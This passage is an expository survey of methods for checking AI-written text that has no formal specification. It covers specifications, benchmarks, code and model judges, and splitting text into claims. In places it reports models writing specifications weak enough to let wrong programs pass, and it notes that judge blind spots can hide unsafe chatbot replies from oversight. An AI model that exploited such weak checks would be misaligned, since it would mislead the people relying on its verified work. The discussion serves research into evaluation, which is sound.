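# Checking AI-written summaries, advice and essays that have no formal specification

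## What a formal specification is, and why a summary has none

People use language models to write summaries, advice, explanations and essays, and someone then has to decide whether the result is good enough to rely on. That decision can be exact for some machine output, such as a sorted list or the sum of two numbers. Engineers can write a formal specification, which states in a formal language what counts as a correct answer, and then test the program against it or prove that the program always meets it. Proving this is called formal verification. The practice goes back to Alan Turing, but engineers apply it to very little software because the proofs take so much labour. An essay has no such specification, so checkers combine programs, language models and human judgement. They test the few properties a program can test, break the text into single statements and compare those with a source,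 look for omissions, and grade the rest against written criteria.

A *formal specification* states exactly which outputs are acceptable for a given input, so that someone can check a program or a proof against it. A *checker* is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output, whether carried out by a program, a language model, a person or some combination. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that write programs together with proofs of their correctness. It distinguishes the specification from the documentation, which describes in ordinary words what the program is for. The specification expresses that intent in a formal language, giving the types of input and output, the conditions the input must satisfy (preconditions) and the conditions the output must satisfy (postconditions).

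### Sorting

Sorting a list of numbers is the usual example. An output is correct if it meets two conditions:

1. Order: no number in the output is smaller than the one before it.
2. Same items: every value occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input.

Suppose the input is 3, 1, 2, 1. The output 1, 1, 2, 3 meets both conditions. The output 1, 2, 3 is in order but fails the second condition because it has lost a 1. A program that always returns an empty list meets the order condition, because an empty list has no neighbouring pair that could be out of order, so only the second condition rules it out.

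A checker for these conditions takes a few lines of code. It compares neighbouring values in the output, then counts how often each value occurs in the input and in the output. It does not need to sort anything itself, and it works equally well whether a person, a program or a language model produced the list. Checking one output is much easier than proving a program correct, because a proof has to cover infinitely many possible inputs.

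Even for sorting, somebody has to choose the condition. Henglein (2008), in *What is a sorting function?*, treats sorting as a mathematical transformation from input to output, regardless of running time or how the program stores its data, and develops stable sorting as a separate notion. A sort is stable if items that compare as equal keep their original order, which matters to someone who sorts an alphabetical staff list by department and wants names to stay alphabetical within each department. For that person, the two conditions above are a *partial specification*, which is an exact or nearly exact condition on some properties of an output that leaves the others open.

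A checker can accept a bad output (a *false pass*) or reject a good one (a *false alarm*). A badly chosen specification produces both, even when the machinery that applies it is flawless. Bursuc and colleagues inspected by hand five randomly chosen successes for each programming language and data source, and found that models had given trivial solutions where a weak specification allowed them. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so in roughly a quarter of these successes the proof established something other than what the task's designers intended.

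Language models that write the specifications themselves make the same kind of mistake. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) includes a programming problem in which paired numbers must have no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a condition requiring only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows the pair 3 and 6. On another problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an overcomplicated condition that rejected correct solutions. The weak condition is more dangerous, because a wrong program can then have a valid proof. *Spec-Harness* (2026) includes a simpler example, a function that swaps the case of a letter. The model's specification covered only lowercase input and required only that the result be some capital letter, so a program that turned every lowercase letter into Q would have satisfied it. The automatic verifier accepted this specification, as well as one whose only postcondition was "true",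 which every program meets.

### A summary beside the sort

The following trial is invented. The source text reads:

> For 12 weeks, 400 adults aged 40 to 65 with mild high blood pressure took drug A or a placebo. Systolic pressure fell by 8 mmHg on average with the drug and by 3 mmHg with the placebo. Of those on the drug, 12% reported dizziness, compared with 4% on the placebo. The trial excluded people with kidney disease.

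An AI system produces this summary:

> Drug A lowers blood pressure. In a trial of 400 people it cut systolic pressure by 8 mmHg. Side effects were rare.

Checking a summary the way one checks a sort would require a condition that all acceptable summaries of the source meet and no others do. The rough counterpart of the order condition is that the source must support every statement in the summary. Researchers study this relation as textual entailment, which depends on what a typical reader of the source would conclude, so it is less exact than comparing two numbers. An empty summary would meet even an exact version of this condition, just as an empty list meets the order condition.

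Sorting's second condition closed this gap by requiring the output to keep every item, but a summary that kept every item of its source would be a copy. A condition for summaries would have to specify which facts can be left out. The source above contains about ten facts: the 12 weeks, the 400 people, their ages, the mild high blood pressure, the comparison with a placebo, the two falls in pressure, the two rates of dizziness and the exclusion of people with kidney disease. If a summary has room for four of them, there are 210 ways to choose, and each can give a short summary that is true to the source. A patient with kidney disease needs to know about the exclusion. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug would want the placebo figure, because blood pressure fell by 3 mmHg in people who took no drug, compared with 8 mmHg in those who did.

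Partial specifications are easy to write. One could require a summary to have fewer than 30 words and to use only numbers that occur in the source. The AI summary passes both tests, since it has 22 words and its numbers, 400 and 8, are both in the source. But it lets readers credit the drug with the whole 8 mmHg, and it describes the side effects as rare even though one patient in eight had dizziness.

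Someone could go further and list what any summary of this trial must contain, such as the placebo figure, both dizziness rates and the exclusion. Such a list, which graders call a rubric, would catch the faults in this summary. But someone with some idea of who the readers are has to write it, and the next source will need a different one.

### Decidable, undecidable, unspecified

People who argue about whether machines can check text often run together three situations that call for different remedies.

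Some exact conditions are decidable, which means a program can always check them and stop with the right answer. For example, a program can check whether a list is sorted or whether a quotation appears word for word in a source. It can also check whether an argument built only from "and", "or", "not" and "if" is valid, once somebody has written it in symbols. If the argument has *n* basic statements, the program tries all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. The argument is valid if no combination makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

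Other conditions are exact although no program can apply them in every case. The standard example is whether an arbitrary program will eventually halt or run for ever. Turing's proof starts by supposing that a program H always answers this question correctly. One could then build a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D runs for ever if H answers that the program halts, and halts if H answers that it runs for ever. When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong, so H cannot exist. The validity of arguments that use "every" and "some" is another example. First-order logic, the standard formal language for these arguments, defines validity exactly, and a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid argument. On an invalid argument the search may never end, and Alonzo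 Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine whether every such argument is valid.

In the remaining situation, nobody has an exact condition to apply. "Relevant", "clear" and "balanced" are easy to apply in some cases. Everyone would agree, for example, that a weather forecast is irrelevant as a summary of the trial. But there is no agreed way to apply these words in borderline cases. Two competent readers can know every fact about the drug, the trial and the wording and still disagree about whether a summary without the placebo figure is balanced.

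| Question about a text | Situation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does every number in the summary occur in the source? | Decidable | A program compares two finite lists |
| Does the conclusion follow from premises already in first-order logic? | Undecidable in general | The definition is exact, but no program settles every case |
| Does the logical translation capture what the writer meant? | Unspecified | The writer's words often allow several translations |
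| Is the summary balanced? | Unspecified | Informed readers apply the word differently |

The halting problem is therefore a poor reason to think that no program can check an essay. There are finitely many texts of up to, say, 1,000 words, so a program exists to decide any exactly defined yes-or-no property of them, even if that program is just an enormous table listing the answer for each text. To fill in the table for "balanced", someone would first have to decide exactly what the word covers. Faster computers do not help with that, and a more capable model helps only partly. It may imitate a given reader's verdicts more closely, but where two readers differ, somebody still has to choose which of them it should imitate.

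### Measuring a checker without an exact condition

Where a specification exists, it also determines which of the checker's verdicts are mistakes. For a summary, people usually have to judge that themselves. Suppose an editor reads 100 summaries and finds 20 of them bad. A checker passes 5 of the 20 bad ones and rejects 8 of the 80 good ones. Its false pass rate is 25%, its false alarm rate is 10%, and it is right 87 times out of 100. A checker that accepted everything would be right 80 times out of 100, but its false pass rate would be 100%. When most of the texts are good, a single accuracy figure can hide a checker's failure to catch the bad ones.

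All of these rates take the editor's word for which summaries are bad. A second editor would probably mark a somewhat different set, and it helps to know how different. Simple agreement is misleading here, since two people who pass most texts will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own pass rate but gave verdicts independently of the other.

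Suppose two judges agree on 80 of 100 texts and each passes 70. Then they both pass 60, they both reject 20, and each passes 10 that the other rejects. By chance they would both pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the texts and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the expected agreement, pₑ, is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

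The same 80% agreement can mean much less. If each judge passes 90 of 100 texts and they agree on 80, all 80 agreements are passes. Chance agreement is then 0.82 and kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the judges are right, because they can share a blind spot. Two editors who both overlook the missing placebo figure will agree about the trial summary and both be wrong.

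### The dispute over provable guarantees

Some researchers want AI systems to have the kind of assurance that a verified sorting program has. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a design with three parts, the first two of them mathematical. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

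The paper acknowledges that formal specification is harder for text, and gives the example of requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it and the world they live in, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Requiring instead that the system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful would call for a reliable way of reading beliefs out of a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, with borderline cases on which people disagree. A measurable stand-in may track harm well enough in normal use but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the stand-in. In the paper's worked examples, the specification for translating code between programming languages is that the two programs be equivalent and that the new one lack certain classes of security flaw, which engineers can make exact. The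 specification for a medical adviser is that the system diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment, which the paper leaves in ordinary words.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that the three-part design only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. One of the proposal's co-authors has published a reply to this and similar objections, arguing that the model need not be exact so long as it errs on the cautious side. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true and useful without giving the temperature. The co-author adds that any approach to safety rests on assumptions, and this one at least lets outsiders audit them. But the co-author grants that a formal specification of safety does not look feasible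 for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems.

Critics have replied that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the method can work, but powerful AI in general to show why it matters. That complaint has some force against the wider programme. Another co-author argues in its defence that a definition of harm is sometimes unnecessary, because a safety board could approve a list of DNA sequences in advance and the synthesis machine would refuse to make any other. This seems right for DNA machines, but an equivalent system for text would return only answers that somebody had already approved, so it could not summarise a trial published yesterday.

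*What is Harm?*, a preprint by Young (2025), goes further than these critics and claims to prove that nobody can ever specify harm completely. The proof compares two quantities from information theory. The entropy of true harm measures how uncertain one is, before consulting any rules, whether a given situation is harmful. The mutual information between true harm and the specification measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem states that the mutual information is always smaller than the entropy. In a proof sketch, Young argues that true harm is external to the specification and so contains information the specification lacks, whereas a complete specification would lack none.

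The first step assumes nearly all of the conclusion. A specification can capture something that is defined elsewhere. If a hospital defines fever as a temperature above 38 degrees, a program that copies the threshold captures that external definition completely. To prove the theorem, one would have to show that harm, unlike fever, can never be fully described, and the sketch assumes this without argument. The preprint's further results are labelled conjectures. The remaining observation, that people attach different meanings to "harm", is more modest, but it is worth measuring and does not depend on the theorem.

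*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds no system that turns ambiguous requirements in natural language into correct and complete formal specifications across open-ended tasks. Some researchers write a formal specification but leave an undefined word in it, such as "safe", to a judge. *Lumos* (2025) does this for a chatbot that is asked three questions in a row about buying illegal drugs. An outside judge scores each reply 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, and a conversation meets the specification if all three replies score 1. The method samples 1,000 conversations and computes a bound with 95% confidence. If all 1,000 passed, the bound would put the failure rate below about 0.4%. The bound accounts for sampling error but assumes the judge's verdicts are correct. If the judge never counted tips on avoiding the police as unsafe, the bound would be the same however many such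 tips the chatbot gave.

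## Separating what a program can test from what needs judgement

The first step in checking a text without a full specification is to list everything the instruction or the reader asks of it, one requirement per line, and mark those with an exact condition that code can test. These include length limits, required or forbidden words, the number of headings and valid JSON (a standard format for passing data between programs). Code can also check that every quotation occurs word for word in the source, although someone has to decide whether curly and straight quotation marks count as the same character. A person or a language model checks the remaining requirements.

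Suppose an editor wants four things from a summary of the blood pressure trial.

| Requirement | Possible test | Errors the test makes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 words | Count the words | None, once someone has defined a word |
| Gives the sample size | Search for "400" | Accepts "400 mg"; rejects "four hundred adults" |
| Names the main side effect | Search for "dizziness" | Accepts "no dizziness"; rejects "some felt dizzy" |
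| Is fair to the evidence | None | |

A program can check the word limit exactly, but searching for "400" can't reliably show whether a summary gives the sample size, even though anyone can look that number up. The search only compares characters, while the requirement concerns what the number describes. A summary that says "Patients took 400 mg of drug A daily" passes, even though it invents a dose and never mentions how many people took part. The editor could require "400" to come directly before "people", "adults" or "patients". That rules out "400 mg", but it also rejects "a sample of 400" and accepts "Researchers now plan to enrol 400 people". English has no fixed list of ways to state a sample size, so each new pattern tends to bring new errors.

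The search is still useful for finding omissions. If a summary contains neither "400" nor "four hundred", it almost certainly lacks the sample size, and nobody needs to read it to find that out. If it contains either, someone has to read the sentence to check that the number refers to the sample size.

Even with formatting, a program can test only some aspects. It can find a broken table in Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for headings and lists. But as Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) point out in *FMBench*, a document can be technically well formed and still be inconsistent or hard to read. Their "structure score" is also inexact, because it measures how similar a language model's summary of the output is to its summary of a reference document.

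### Benchmarks made of exact tests

Researchers have built large test sets from requirements that a program can check, to measure how well models follow instructions. The best known is IFEval, which Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement, such as a maximum number of words, and a short program checks each type.

IFEval scores responses in two ways, because exact tests can raise false alarms over trivial things. A model asked to write a post entirely in lower case may do so but begin with the line "Here is your post:". The strict test rejects this response. The loose test, according to *SP^2DPO* (2026), also tries versions without the emphasis marks, the first line or the last line, and passes the response if any version meets the requirement. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can write in lower case, but someone who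 publishes the post automatically still ends up with the extra line.

Scores on IFEval are now near the ceiling. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.9% for GPT-5. Dong and colleagues then made nine variants of each prompt by rewording it, adding a requirement or changing a detail, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". GPT-5 passed all ten versions of a prompt only 78.4% of the time. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model's next text will follow its instructions, and anyone who cares about a word limit should count the words every time. Dong and colleagues also ran an automatic validity check on IFEval's original prompts, and many of those it flagged turned out to be flawed or ambiguous.

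IFBench, a harder successor from 2025, has 58 types of requirement and a program to check each one. FollowBench also covers style, content and situation, and uses a language model as the judge. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses FollowBench to test a training method on instructions that code cannot check.

Most real instructions contain several requirements at once. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 requirements per prompt, drawn from 36 types that code can decide. One prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses only words of one to eight letters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". With *k* requirements in the prompt, the average chance of meeting any single one was close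 to

72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

so each added requirement lowered the chance for all of them to about 92% of its previous value. At eight requirements, models met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight only 5.7% of the time.

The 5.7% is so much lower than the 41% because failures on different requirements were nearly independent, so the chances multiply. A model that met each of eight requirements 90% of the time would meet all eight only about 43% of the time. Multiplying 41% by itself eight times gives less than 0.1%, so the 5.7% probably comes mostly from the few strongest models. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15, became more likely to fail than to meet the whole list at seven requirements, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Telling a model to plan first made no difference. Letting it correct its own draft, or taking the best of five attempts, moved the threshold by only one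 or two requirements. Newer models may handle longer lists, but a long list will probably still lead to texts that break one item, and a program can identify which one.

Vasileva also had to discard about 98% of the randomly drawn sets of 12 requirements because the requirements in them conflicted. An editor whose summaries keep failing should therefore check that some text could meet every requirement. It also helps to look for a common cause when several tests fail together. For example, if a text must have five sentences whose first letters spell a given word, adding a sixth will usually make it fail both the sentence count and the spelling test.

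### Writing code only where it is exact

People wrote those tests for types of requirement they had chosen in advance. Ordinary instructions contain requirements that nobody anticipated, so some newer systems have a language model write the tests. But the model might write a search for "400" and treat the result as exact.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a training method with a safeguard against code that only approximates a requirement. A model turns each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and a second step asks whether code could answer each one. The model may write a Python function only if it is sure that the function checks the requirement exactly, and the designers limit code to syntax and format. Otherwise the model must return "NONE" or defer to a human expert, which the designers call the safest choice 95%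 of the time. In practice the expert is another language model. It scores every item from 0 to 100, and the pipeline averages 25 such scores. Where a function exists, the pipeline counts its result as 0 or 100 and averages it with the language model's score.

The designers' instructions include two examples. In the first, a course plan must include two mid-term exams and a final exam, and the model should defer because a plan can describe the exams in many ways. In the second, a text must contain some Arabic, and the model should write code that looks for characters in the Arabic ranges of Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. But Persian and Urdu also use the Arabic script, so this code would accept a text written entirely in Persian, which is the same kind of error as in the search for "400".

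A similar error occurred in practice with an instruction to translate a greeting into Spanish. One checklist question was whether the text was in Spanish. The code gave full marks to a jumble of fragments from several languages, while the judge gave it 0. Averaging the two scores reduces the effect of faulty code, but also that of correct code. If a program correctly gives 0 to a text that is over its word limit and the judge gives 90, the text still gets 45. It is better to use the program's score alone when the test is trusted to be exact, and the judge's score alone otherwise.

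The evidence that the code helped is mixed. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions, it met all the requirements in FollowBench 75.3% of the time with code and judge together, 73.8% with the judge alone and 73.6% with code alone. A model without instruction training did better when they left out the code, 55.3% against 51.7%. Graders also have to decide whether to write code or defer when they turn a rubric's criteria into programs.

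### Systems that generate and combine tests

Code has the clearest advantage over a judge on requirements that involve counting. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built a checker in which a language model splits an instruction into requirements. The model writes Python code to check requirements such as word counts and keywords, and writes questions for a judge model to check topic and tone. A solver, a program for working with logical formulas, then combines the verdicts, so the system can handle instructions containing "or" and "if".

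Su and colleagues tested the combined system on 820 pairs of instructions and texts, using GPT-4.1 for every step that needs a model. Of the 429 texts that broke their instructions, a plain GPT-4.1 judge passed 347 and the combined system passed 23. The plain judge tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. It rejected only 2 of the 391 texts that followed their instructions, while the combined system rejected 18, but it accepted about nine in ten of all the texts. The test set is easy for both systems, because its only requirements that need judgement concern topic and tone. Su and colleagues left out qualities such as clarity and fluency because readers disagree about them.

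All 23 false passes occurred because the model changed the text when passing it to the checking code, which then correctly approved the altered version. Ordinary software can avoid this by passing the original file directly to the test. Of the 18 false alarms, 12 came from wrong verdicts on topic or tone, and four arose when the generated code failed and the system fell back on the judge.

The approach also depends on putting each requirement in the right group. The smaller GPT-4o-mini misclassified at least one requirement in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". With this model, the combined system accepted only about a quarter of the good texts, far fewer than the model accepted as a plain judge.

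Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start from examples instead of instructions. They give a model a set of outputs labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and it writes a few Python functions that should all return "true" for the acceptable ones. A second prompt is used to diagnose the false passes and false alarms and a third to rewrite the functions, and the cycle repeats for 20 steps. On IFBench, the resulting sets of functions scored between 39.5 and 81.5 on F1, a combined measure of false passes and false alarms on which 100 is perfect. The score depended heavily on which model wrote the code, with GPT-5.4 mini lowest and Gemini 3.1 Pro highest. Across the study's four benchmarks, the search tended to replace tests for whether an item was present with tests for whether parts of an answer agreed with each other. The functions are only partly exact, because a language model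 first extracts the values they use from the text.

Model-written tests are often too strict. People who reviewed such tests for *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, found a Markdown test that required a heading, a list and emphasis together, when any one should have been enough. They also found a JSON format test that checked word count, which belonged to a separate requirement.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this strictness on a larger scale, though not for prose. Its 222 tasks involve agents, which are models that use software tools to do work such as cancelling a booking or fixing a bug. Each of 19 models wrote a checker for every task, and the researchers ran the checkers on hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra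 had the best overall score, accepting 67% of valid solutions and rejecting 95% of invalid ones. Most of the wrong rejections that the researchers analysed came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task, so a high rejection rate is weak evidence that a checker can tell good solutions from bad ones.

In one shopping task, a model-written checker identified office items from a keyword list that lacked "headphones", so it counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine correct solutions. The models had tested their checkers before submitting them, but in the cases that Yin and colleagues examined, either the trial solutions happened to satisfy the mistaken condition or no correct solution had ever passed. Human-written checkers also had faults. The researchers dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks, 35 of them because a program that read test results counted skipped tests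 as passes.

An editor can guard against the same problem by trying each test on good texts worded differently from the one its author had in mind, and on bad texts that resemble good ones. For the sample size, the simple search for "400" would wrongly reject "Four hundred adults took part" and wrongly accept "Patients took 400 mg daily".

### A summary that passes every test

Suppose the editor has done all this and now requires fewer than 40 words, the number 400 directly before a word for people, the word "dizziness", and no number that is missing from the source. This summary passes:

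> In a 12-week trial of 400 adults, systolic pressure fell by 3 mmHg with drug A and 8 mmHg with the placebo. Dizziness affected 4% on the drug and 12% on the placebo.

The summary has 33 words, and every number in it appears in the source. But it swaps the two groups, so the drug seems to work less well than the placebo and to cause less dizziness. The tests miss this error because they compare characters, and the swap doesn't change which numbers appear.

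Requiring exact quotations would not solve this. "Systolic pressure fell by 8 mmHg" appears word for word in the source, but quoting it without the placebo figure misleads readers just as the first summary of the trial did. A summary can also pass while recommending the drug to people with kidney disease, whom the trial excluded. The swapped groups are the easiest of these errors to catch because they contradict particular sentences in the source, so a reader who compares the two texts statement by statement will find them.

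## Splitting a text into claims and combining the verdicts

To compare two texts statement by statement, a checker first has to decide what counts as one statement. A sentence is usually too big. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence, and about 40% of the sentences mixed information that the source supported with information that it didn't. A single verdict on such a sentence hides either the error or the correct part. Many checkers therefore split the text into *claims*, single statements that they judge separately.

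These checkers usually measure *faithfulness*, meaning whether a given source supports a claim. This differs from truth because the source may contain errors or leave out true claims.

### From text to score

A typical claim-based checker works in five steps:

1. Extract: a language model lists the claims in the text as short sentences with one piece of information each.
2. Rewrite: the model changes each claim so that it makes sense alone. In the trial summary, "it cut systolic pressure by 8 mmHg" becomes "drug A cut systolic pressure by 8 mmHg".
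3. Drop: the model removes anything that nobody could check, such as "ask your doctor about drug A".
4. Judge: a person or a model decides whether the source supports each remaining claim.
5. Combine: a formula turns the verdicts into one score or one decision.

Min and colleagues introduced the best-known version. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and used Wikipedia as the source. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the list of claims and human annotators corrected it. A second group of annotators marked each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. For a text *y*, the score is

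f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) / (all claims in y)

and a system's score is the average over the texts it produced, leaving out the prompts it declined to answer. An irrelevant claim therefore lowers the score as much as an unsupported one. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but most later checkers still use the method.

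The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they come close to meeting these conditions. Even so, when they examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, five were matters of opinion, three were annotators' mistakes, and one came from an inconsistent Wikipedia article. Advice and essays contain many more opinions, and their claims differ more in importance.

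The score also favors texts that say little, since a text whose only claim is supported gets 100%. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims by searching Google and adds a target number of facts, *K*. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the resulting score, F1@K, as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims that are supported) and recall (the number of supported claims divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1). A text with three supported claims out of five and a target of eight has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.375 and an F1@8 of about 0.46. In the SAFE results, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. F1@K doesn't measure how important the facts are, so a summary can reach the target with trivial details.

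VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that someone could verify. *DecMetrics* (2025) explains that without this step, a checker could treat examples and hypothetical cases as factual claims and penalise a text unfairly. But dropping claims can hide faults. If a model drops "side effects were rare" as too vague to check, the checker misses one of the trial summary's errors and gives the summary a higher score.

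### The trial summary, split two ways

The AI summary of the blood pressure trial has three sentences. The second could mean simply that pressure fell by 8 mmHg, or that the drug caused the whole fall, even though pressure also fell by 3 mmHg with the placebo.

| Sentence | Source supports the sentence? | Claims in it | Source supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A lowers blood pressure. | Yes | Drug A lowers blood pressure | Yes |
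| In a trial of 400 people it cut systolic pressure by 8 mmHg. | Yes, read as a mere report | The trial had 400 people | Yes |
| | | Systolic pressure fell by 8 mmHg | Yes |
| | | The drug caused the whole fall of 8 mmHg | No |
| Side effects were rare. | No | Side effects were rare | No |

The summary scores 2 out of 3 when split into sentences and 3 out of 5 when split into claims. An editor who accepts anything above 65% would accept the same summary in the first case and reject it in the second. Adding true details also raises the score. If the summary gave the 12 weeks, the age range and the mild high blood pressure, it would score 6 out of 8 with both errors still in place.

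Under a strict rule, a text passes only if every part passes. The trial summary then scores 0 however the editor splits it, and adding true details does not raise its score.

### Restoring context without repairing the text

The rewriting step must add enough context for someone to judge the claim without changing what the text asserted. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses grammatical rules to find claims that do not stand alone. In its example, the second of two claims about Albert Einstein reads "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". The rules detect the missing name, and a repair step restores it. Other rules check for near-duplicates and for extra clauses that should be separate claims. Rules like these easily detect an unexplained "he", but they are less likely to detect a missing comparison group, because "pressure fell by 8 mmHg" is grammatically complete without one.

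A language model can restore more of the missing context, but it may also correct the text. Suppose it rewrites "it cut systolic pressure by 8 mmHg" as "systolic pressure fell by 8 mmHg on average in patients taking drug A". The source supports the new sentence, but the rewrite removes the suggestion that the drug caused the whole fall. The prompt in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) therefore forbids the model to change or add factual claims. It also forbids claims that reflect the methodological decisions of a review's authors. A similar rule applied to the trial could drop the claim that it excluded people with kidney disease. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) instead tell the model to copy claims word for word so that it cannot correct them. However, a copied claim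 may keep an unexplained "it".

*VetScore* (2026), a checker for veterinary answers, includes a manual review of 120 splits. Eleven had problems, most often a slight change of meaning. Correcting them moved the scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average, and the average over all 120 by only 0.006. Splitting errors of this kind therefore matter little when comparing systems across many texts, though one error can still determine whether a single text passes or fails.

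### How finely to split

Very small claims can leave out conditions stated in the original sentence. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments". RefChecker, a tool that splits text into subject, relation and object, produces "France has population of 64.5 million" as one of its claims, without the date or the exclusion. A checker might reject that claim on finding a figure for another year, or one that includes the overseas departments. VeriScore keeps everything in one claim, so a wrong year would make the whole claim fail even if the population figure were correct.

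Liu and colleagues keep the core claim and attach the date and the exclusion as *qualifiers*, which count separately, so a wrong year loses one point out of three. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, their scores had an average error about 4–10% smaller than VeriScore's, measured against scores based on human annotations. Partial credit is less suitable when a wrong qualifier could cause harm. If a source supports only the core of "Drug A is safe for people with kidney disease", the sentence would get half marks for its core claim and one qualifier, which is far too generous.

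The number of claims depends heavily on which tool splits the text. From the same 200 answers, RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims and VeriScore 10,686. A score of 80% therefore means little unless the reader knows which tool was used. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covers that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

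Splitting does not always make the final verdict more accurate. On short claims that came with their evidence, Liu and colleagues got the best results without splitting. With the larger of two models, judging the claim whole scored 86.2 on F1, against 81.1 to 85.9 for three splitting methods. One cause was that wrongly rejecting a single part led to rejecting the whole claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) compares splitting methods in six settings, and no method does best in all of them. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), the best claim size also depends on the model that judges the claim.

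*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear gain from splitting only when the model received both the correct label and the matching evidence for each smaller claim. The study split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and people labelled each one and marked the relevant sentences in news articles. A model that judged whole rumours scored 56.4 on F1. Giving it the smaller claims with their correct labels and matching sentences raised this to 62.7. With the correct labels but the full set of articles after every claim, it scored 58.7, a gain that could be due to chance. With the matching sentences but no labels, it scored 54.9, below the score for whole rumours. On a second dataset, with neither labels nor matched evidence, splitting lowered the score from 75.5 to 68.8.

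The best of these results is an upper limit, because real checkers do not start with correct labels. For an editor, the results suggest splitting long texts, finding the relevant passage for each claim, and judging a short statement as a whole if its parts depend on each other.

### Strict and averaged verdicts

The strict rule matches what most people mean by a faithful summary, but a single mistake by the judge can fail a good text. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of good claims, and its errors are independent. A flawless text with 35 claims, about the length of the ChatGPT biographies, then has a 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, chance of passing. Averaging the verdicts would give the same text a score of about 98%.

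Oukelmoun and colleagues combine the two approaches. They score each claim by how strongly the source supports it minus how strongly the source contradicts it. If any claim scores zero or less, the whole text fails, whatever the other scores are. Otherwise they take the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores, so that a low score counts for more than in an ordinary average. Four claims at 0.9 and one at 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.74 and a geometric mean of 0.58, which still passes because the cutoff is 0.5.

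People who label summaries may not apply the strict rule either. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this on four benchmarks for evaluating faithfulness checkers, which label each whole summary faithful or unfaithful. Officially, one bad sentence makes a summary unfaithful. They split the summaries into sentences and had five open-weight models judge each one: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They then combined the sentence verdicts using both the minimum, which is 1 only if every sentence passes, and the mean, which is the share that pass. If two sentences pass and one fails, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67.

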